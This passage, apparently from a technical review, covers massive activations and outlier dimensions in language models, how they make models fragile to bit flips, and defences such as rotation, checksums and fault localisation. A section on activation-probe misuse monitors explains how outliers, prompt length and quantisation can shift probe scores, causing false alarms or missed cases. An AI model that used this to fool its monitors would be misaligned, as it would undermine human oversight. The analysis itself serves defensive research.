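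Their evidence about what the dimensions mean comes from individual tokens. In a biology question given to Gemma-2-2B, dimension 334 averaged 2,048 across the layers at the start-of-text marker. Its values were 147 at "biology", 138 at "Krebs" and 130 at "respiration". In mathematics questions, it was large at mathematical terms. Dimension 2106 also responded to terms such as "ATP", but never rose above 44 in the biology example.

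Roh and colleagues rank dimensions by their average over all tokens, which mixes the constant value at the marker with the values at topic words. In a 100-token prompt on any subject, the marker's 2,048 alone adds about 20 to the average of dimension 334. That may be one reason this dimension ranks first in both biology and mathematics, but a constant can't explain the values at topic words.

Changing only the top-ranked dimensions also steered the model better than changing all of them, raising average accuracy by 3.1% instead of 1.5%. Roh and colleagues report the best setting they found for each method, so both gains would probably be smaller in practice.

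Earlier work had found task information in a different kind of outlier. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) define an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average, so a value that stays constant from text to text cannot make a dimension qualify. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, then tried to do each task with a single threshold on the dimension that varied most. This gave an average accuracy of 79.7% in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model, and 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6%.

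A third kind of outlier dimension appears in the last layer. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 38 dimensions in each of eight models that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. In Pythia-12B, zeroing all 36 of these dimensions lowered next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made the model choose rare words more often. When only those 36 dimensions were kept, the model mostly predicted words like "the" and "a". In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions made almost no difference.

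| Work | What counts as an outlier | What it seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | One extreme value at a spike token | A near-constant |
| Roh and colleagues | A dimension with a large average over tokens | Partly a constant, partly the topic |
| Rudman and colleagues | A dimension with high variance between sentences | The answer to a fine-tuned task, in some models |
| Macocco and colleagues | A last-layer dimension that is large for most inputs | A preference for frequent words, in most models |

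Most of the dispute therefore arises because the two sides are describing different objects. Both occur in dimensions like 334, which hold a constant at one token and information about the topic at others. Replacing the value at the start-of-text marker with its average would lose nothing, but deleting the whole dimension would also remove the topic information.

### Monitors that read activations

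Activation monitors, or probes, are often linear classifiers. A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from a hidden state $h$ and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to look for misuse, and pass suspicious cases to a language model for a closer check. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes use hidden states from all layers, while Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer. In most open models, massive activations are present in the middle layers.

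According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, in which one model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds it from that description. If the training score gives large dimensions more weight, a description could score well and still miss much of the activation's content, as with sparse autoencoders.

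Linear classifiers can work despite outliers, since those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did best in the layers that contain massive activations. The risks below are inferences from arithmetic and from measurements made for other purposes. Nobody seems to have published a test of how outliers affect the error rate of a deployed monitor.

A classifier trained on hidden states may rely on an outlier dimension even if an ordinary dimension is more informative, because training usually penalises large weights. To change the score by 1, a dimension with values around 40 needs a weight of only 0.025, while a dimension with values around 1 needs a weight of 1. Under the common penalty on squared weights, the larger weight is penalised 1,600 times as much. Standardising the inputs removes the outlier dimension's advantage.

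Many classifiers average the hidden states of a text before scoring it, which is riskier. In Llama-2-7B, the largest massive activation is about 2,557. If it occurs at one token, it adds 128 to the average of a 20-token prompt but only 2.6 to that of a 1,000-token prompt. With a weight of 0.01 on that dimension, the short prompt's score would be about 1.3 higher solely because of its length. A classifier trained only on long texts could then raise false alarms on short ones. A full stop or newline that becomes a second spike token would have a similar effect.

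Quantisation could also shift a monitor's scores. Suppose the scores on harmless text follow a bell curve and the threshold gives one false alarm in 1,000. If quantisation raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to nearly five in 1,000. A shift in the other direction would make the monitor miss more real cases. The size of the shift depends on the model and the quantisation method, so an operator would have to measure it and reset the threshold.

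Some effects of quantisation are certain because they follow from the method. If engineers rotate the residual stream, they have to rotate the classifier's weights too, or its scores become meaningless. If they add a prefix to every prompt to hold the massive activations, those activations no longer appear in the prompt itself or affect averages taken over it.

### A constant as a warning sign

If a value hardly ever changes, a shift in it might show that someone has altered the model. In Llama-2-13B, the larger massive activation varies between texts by only about 1% of its size, so a change of 5% would stand out. In Llama-2-7B, it normally varies by more than 5%, so a change of that size would not be unusual. The ratio between the two affected dimensions should be steadier, because the weights of the amplifying block determine it.

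The start-of-text marker would give the clearest signal, because an operator could record its hidden state once and compare later hidden states with that record. This would make the loss of the super weight in Llama-7B easy to detect, because losing that weight makes the massive activation much smaller.

Such a check would need some tolerance. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 2,622 are 16 apart, and a harmless change in the order of additions can move a result from one to the next. Fine-tuning or quantising the model would also change the value, so an alarm would show only that the computation had changed, not that anyone had tampered with it. A normal reading would be even weaker evidence, because it covers only the computation for one token, and many faults elsewhere would leave that computation almost unchanged.

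## Protecting models against these failures

A fault can bring a model down unnoticed only if all five premises of the single-point-of-failure argument hold, so a protection only has to remove one of them. Rotation spreads a large value over many stored weights, so that no tiny component carries it. Spare copies compensate for a failed component, which the network can't do on its own. Error-correcting memory keeps many disturbances from reaching the weights, and checksums help people notice damage sooner. Developers can also train models to form smaller outliers.

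### How Rotated Robustness works

Liu and Chen designed Rotated Robustness for already trained models with 8-bit weights. It uses the rotation identity explained earlier, but gives each weight matrix its own rotation, which mixes dimensions with large values more thoroughly than other dimensions.

1. The software runs 128 passages of 2,048 tokens through the intact model and records the largest magnitude that each input dimension of each matrix reaches.
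2. It ranks the dimensions by that magnitude and sets a threshold, usually the mean plus six standard deviations. Dimensions above the threshold get full mixing, those far below it get a fixed minimum, and those in between get something in between.
3. Mixing works on pairs. Two values $(a, b)$ become $\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$, and each further round combines larger groups.
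4. A fixed random pattern reverses some of the signs.
5. The software builds the reverse rotation into the weights, rounds them to 8 bits again and stores them. When the model runs, it only has to rotate the inputs.

After $n$ rounds, a single value $x$ has spread to $2^n$ dimensions, each holding $|x|/2^{n/2}$. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (5.7, 5.7, 0, 0) after one round and (4, 4, 4, 4) after two. With 4,096 dimensions, full mixing takes 12 rounds and the minimum is five. The traced one-bit failure in Llama-2-7B involved an input of 9.44, which full mixing reduces to about 0.15 in each dimension. However, contributions from several dimensions can still add up in one dimension, so the method doesn't guarantee that every rotated input is small.

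### Results and costs

Liu and Chen attacked eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The simulated attacker could read the stored weights and chose each bit flip to do as much damage as possible, searching again for every protected version. The table compares Rotated Robustness with ordinary quantisation rotation (QuaRot) and two older defences, FaR and RADAR. FaR (Forget and Rewire) makes unimportant connections share the work of important ones. RADAR stores a short signature for each group of 512 weights and switches off any group whose signature changes. Liu and Chen measured the overhead on four of the models.

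| Protection | Flips until perplexity passed 100 | Bits needed to reproduce a known one-bit failure | Added time, reading the prompt | Added time, generating text | Added storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–18 | 1 | – | – | – |
| FaR | at most 46 | 1–6 | 149–759% | 51–221% | 1.4% |
| RADAR | at most 100 | 2 | 2–5% | −1% to 131% | 0.05% |
| QuaRot rotation | 40 to over 100 | 2,714–12,341 | 14–68% | 4–15% | 0.02–0.10% |
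| Rotated Robustness | 79 to over 100 | 1,906–12,197 | 5–14% | 0.5–10% | 0.10–0.58% |

With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99. The other six models were still below a perplexity of 100 when the test ended at 100 flips. The times for FaR and RADAR are less certain, because Liu and Chen had to adapt both methods to language models on a modern GPU.

Ordinary rotation protects models nearly as well as the new method, failing earlier only on the three smallest models, after 40, 43 and 80 flips, and matching it on the five larger ones. The new method's advantage on the small models depends on how many dimensions it mixes thoroughly. Liu and Chen mix more in models below one billion parameters, a choice that their tests with the same attack supported. With the setting for larger models, SmolLM2-360M passes a perplexity of 100 between 30 and 50 flips, about where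 it fails with ordinary rotation. The new method's clearer benefit is speed, especially when the model processes a prompt. An operator who already uses QuaRot to save memory probably has most of the protection.

Protection depends heavily on which dimensions get the most mixing. When Llama-2-7B got the same amount of mixing but with dimensions chosen at random, its perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.31. This is further evidence that a few flips are so destructive because of the dimensions with large inputs.

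The thousands of bits in the table are what an attacker would need to change to recreate one particular fault in the rotated weights. Breaking a protected model can take far fewer. Recreating that fault in OPT-125M takes 1,906 changes, but the model collapsed after 79 flips when the attacker could choose other bits.

### What rotation leaves exposed

Rotated Robustness protects only the large weight matrices. It doesn't cover the embeddings, the normalisation gains, the scale factors that convert 8-bit integers back to real values, or its own stored settings. These omissions are serious because one wrong scale factor changes every weight that shares it, and the single fatal bits in the 8-bit Gemma-3-12B were in parameters of this kind.

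These exposed parameters are few enough to copy. In an 8-bit Llama-2-7B, the gains and scale factors take up about 6 megabytes, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for the weight matrices. Two spare copies would add less than 0.2% to the model's memory use, and the software could use whichever value at least two of the three copies share. The embeddings are much larger, but a fault in one token's embedding mostly affects texts that contain that token. The start-of-text marker is an exception because it appears in nearly every text, so its embedding is worth copying too.

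Rotation is also no help against failures caused through the input, because the rotated model computes the same function as the original.

### Error correction and checksums

Error-correcting memory protects against many of the errors that rotation doesn't, because it covers every stored number regardless of its role. It uses much more memory than rotation, but it corrects isolated bit flips, which are the most likely accident. It can't help if someone changes the weights through software or before release, because the altered values are then stored as valid data.

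A checksum can detect any of these changes, provided that the reference value comes from a trustworthy copy. Most of the checking time goes to reading all the weights. RADAR's check added about 44 milliseconds per generated token in Qwen2.5-7B, more than doubling the generation time. If the same check ran once a minute, it would take less than 0.1% of the computing time, and a fault could go unnoticed for at most a minute. An attacker can easily restore a very short signature by changing a second bit, so a longer one would be safer.

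Repairing bit flips can do more damage than the flips themselves. In the trials with millions of random flips, RADAR made all four models fail every time, while the unprotected models usually kept working. At that error rate, about 70% of the groups of weights contain at least one flip, so RADAR switched off a large part of each model.

Outliers make it especially risky to repair a corrupted parameter by setting it to zero. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a method for image models that uses the lowest bit of each parameter to check the others and sets the parameter to zero if the check fails. The method kept accuracy above 85% with one wrong bit in 50,000. In Llama-7B, however, a flip in a minor bit of the super weight would probably do no harm, whereas setting that weight to zero destroys the model. Reloading the correct value is much safer.

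Operators could check known super weights more often than other weights, since a model seems to have at most a handful. These extra checks would take very little compute, but they can't replace a check of the whole model, because the critical bits that Guo and colleagues found were spread over several layers.

### Finding the damaged layer

Some systems can't reload the whole model, perhaps because the network is slow or no clean copy is at hand. BitFlipScope tries to narrow down where the corrupted weights are. If a clean copy exists, the software runs the same input through both models and looks for the layer where their hidden states diverge. It then compares hashes of that layer's weights and restores only those that differ.

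Without a clean copy, the software makes each layer's contribution to the residual stream slightly weaker or stronger and measures how much the prediction error changes. It uses eight factors $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4 and adds up the changes for layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{BSS}(\ell)=\sum_{\alpha}\big|\mathrm{Loss}(\ell,\alpha)-\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{base}}\big|$$

A damaged layer should have an abnormal influence on the output, and therefore a score that stands out from the model's typical score. The software can then reduce that layer's contribution to limit the harm. Karamat and colleagues report that they located faults consistently in models of several sizes and recovered much of the lost performance.

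Models with massive activations could be a difficult case for the version without a clean copy. The layer that creates these activations may have an unusually high score even when it is healthy, because the rest of the network depends on its output. If the software mistook it for the damaged layer and switched it off, the massive activations would disappear and a model like Llama-2-7B would collapse. Recording the healthy model's score for every layer before deployment would make this mistake less likely, and would require storing only one number per layer.

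### Restoring a known constant

Stored averages can replace massive activations in an undamaged model, so an operator might also use them to repair a damaged one. Testing this would require damaging a model first.

Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and restored the massive activation, but most of the lost accuracy did not return.

A more recent experiment removed the spikes instead of restoring them, so it is not evidence against the idea. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* replaced the first token's four largest values before each full-attention layer with the average for the same dimensions over the whole prompt. That average is usually far below the spike's normal value because most tokens in a prompt have no spike. Average retrieval accuracy fell from 28.9% to 21.9% in a model with about 340 million parameters and from 47.1% to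 21.9% in one with 1.3 billion.

The same study suggests that restoration would be fast. Once the replacement values were ready, overwriting selected values of the first token added less than 2% to prompt-processing time.

A stored prefix might work better than a stored activation. PrefixQuant computes the keys and values of the spike tokens once and reuses them for every prompt. For a single start-of-text marker in Llama-2-7B, these take about half a megabyte at 16 bits. If an operator computed them on an intact model, a later fault in the layer that creates the massive activations could not destroy the marker's attention sink. Other tokens would still pass through the faulty weight, so some of the damage would remain.

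### Released models with smaller outliers

Several recent open models include the changes that reduced outliers in training experiments. The first four rows of the table rely on Qiu, Huang and colleagues, many of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The next four come from the study of hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with linear attention or a similar method. The hybrid figures average the sink token's height between full-attention layers, so they are lower than its peaks. The Gemma 3 value is the one reported earlier.

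| Model | Relevant design | Size of the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Ordinary attention | Above 1,000 at the first token |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No gate or learned sink reported | Massive activations present |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated attention, hybrid | Peak of 38.5 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sinks | No massive activations found |
| Qwen3.5, 35B to 397B | Gated attention, hybrid | Average of 14–24 |
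| Kimi Linear, 48B | Hybrid | Average of 38–51 |
| Zamba2, 1.2B and 2.7B | Hybrid | Average of 98–308 |
| Nemotron-H, 8B to 56B | Hybrid | Average of 245–413 |
| Gemma 3 | Extra normalisation after each block | Above 65,536 |

The two gated Qwen designs have much smaller outliers than Qwen3-235B. In Qwen3.5, the sink token's largest value is still 4 to 12 times that of ordinary tokens, so the hybrid study describes the model's massive activations as weakened rather than eliminated. The averages of 14 to 24 are well below the usual threshold of 100, though. The values rise before each full-attention layer, but probably not by much, since the averages are 73% to 90% of the lower neighbouring peak.

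A gate alone does not guarantee small activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained a 25-billion-parameter hybrid model with gated attention, and its largest activation was still 1,960. One dimension was large for nearly every token. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS also have dimensions like this, although Qwen3-Next's are small in absolute terms. Reports on GPT-OSS conflict, as noted earlier.

The effect of extra normalisation is even less predictable. It greatly reduced the peak activation in the training runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, but Gemma 3, which also uses it, has the largest activations in the table.

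Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, limits the feed-forward block directly. Each intermediate unit multiplies two numbers, which the model caps at about 4 and 25, so their product can't exceed 100. This could matter for hardware faults, because normalisation doesn't limit the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. The hybrid study trained two models with 393 million parameters to compare this design with the usual one. The peak at the first token before full-attention layers fell only from 261 to 241, and average accuracy on ten tests fell from 49.4% to 44.8%. Most of the loss came from tests of finding one fact hidden in a long text, and the study trained only one model of each kind, so a larger model may not show the same loss.

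Some designs move the outlier without removing it. Learned sinks store the attention sink's key as a parameter, and PreAffine, the learned scaling step before normalisation, stores the large number itself as a parameter. Both make activations smaller, but a fault in the new parameter might then do the damage that a fault in the old outlier would have done. PreAffine also seems to keep some of the old sensitivity to rounding. In the 25-billion-parameter model, 4-bit arithmetic lowered average scores by 2.8 points with PreAffine, compared with 1.5 points with gated attention alone and 1.2 points with GatedNorm, the gate after normalisation. (All three figures include SmoothQuant.)

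### Whether smaller outliers make models more robust

Models with smaller outliers may withstand faults better, but the evidence is indirect. Wang, Larson and colleagues did not test their suggestion about Gemma-2-2B's resistance to bit flips, leaving that to future work.

Hybrid architectures can reduce the dependence on outlier activations without eliminating it. When researchers zeroed the first token's four largest values before every full-attention layer in six small hybrids, average perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1. This was far milder than the collapse of Llama-2-7B, but average accuracy on ten tests still fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, zeroing two values per full-attention layer did almost no harm, but zeroing four reduced accuracy on a search task from 100% to zero. None of the six models had gates on its full-attention layers, so these results provide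 little evidence about Qwen3.5.

Removing massive activations may not be enough, because the amplifier in the traced Llama-2-7B failure was not one of the model's massive activations. A model with gated attention could lose its massive activations but keep the persistently large dimensions that make flipped bits dangerous. If so, GatedNorm should help more than gated attention, since it reduces those dimensions too.

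A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in design and then damage them in the same way. The 7B runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues would be a good starting point because they include models with very different activation peaks but nearly the same perplexity. The test would also need a version with GatedNorm and a few repeat runs of each design to show how much fragility varies by chance.

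The researchers would store each model in 8 bits and flip random bits at the rate that Liu and Chen used. About 600 trials per model would be enough to distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate of 3.4% from a rate of 1%. Comparing rates as low as Llama-2-7B's one in 1,000 would take many thousands of trials. The researchers would also flip bits one at a time in every type of parameter, including the new gates, and record the input that each fatal weight multiplies.

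Finally, they should repeat the trials on a rotated copy of each model. If outliers cause the fragility, rotation should help the ordinary model a lot and the model with the smallest matrix inputs very little. If rotation helps all the models equally, the designs with smaller residual peaks have not removed the large inputs that matter for bit flips.
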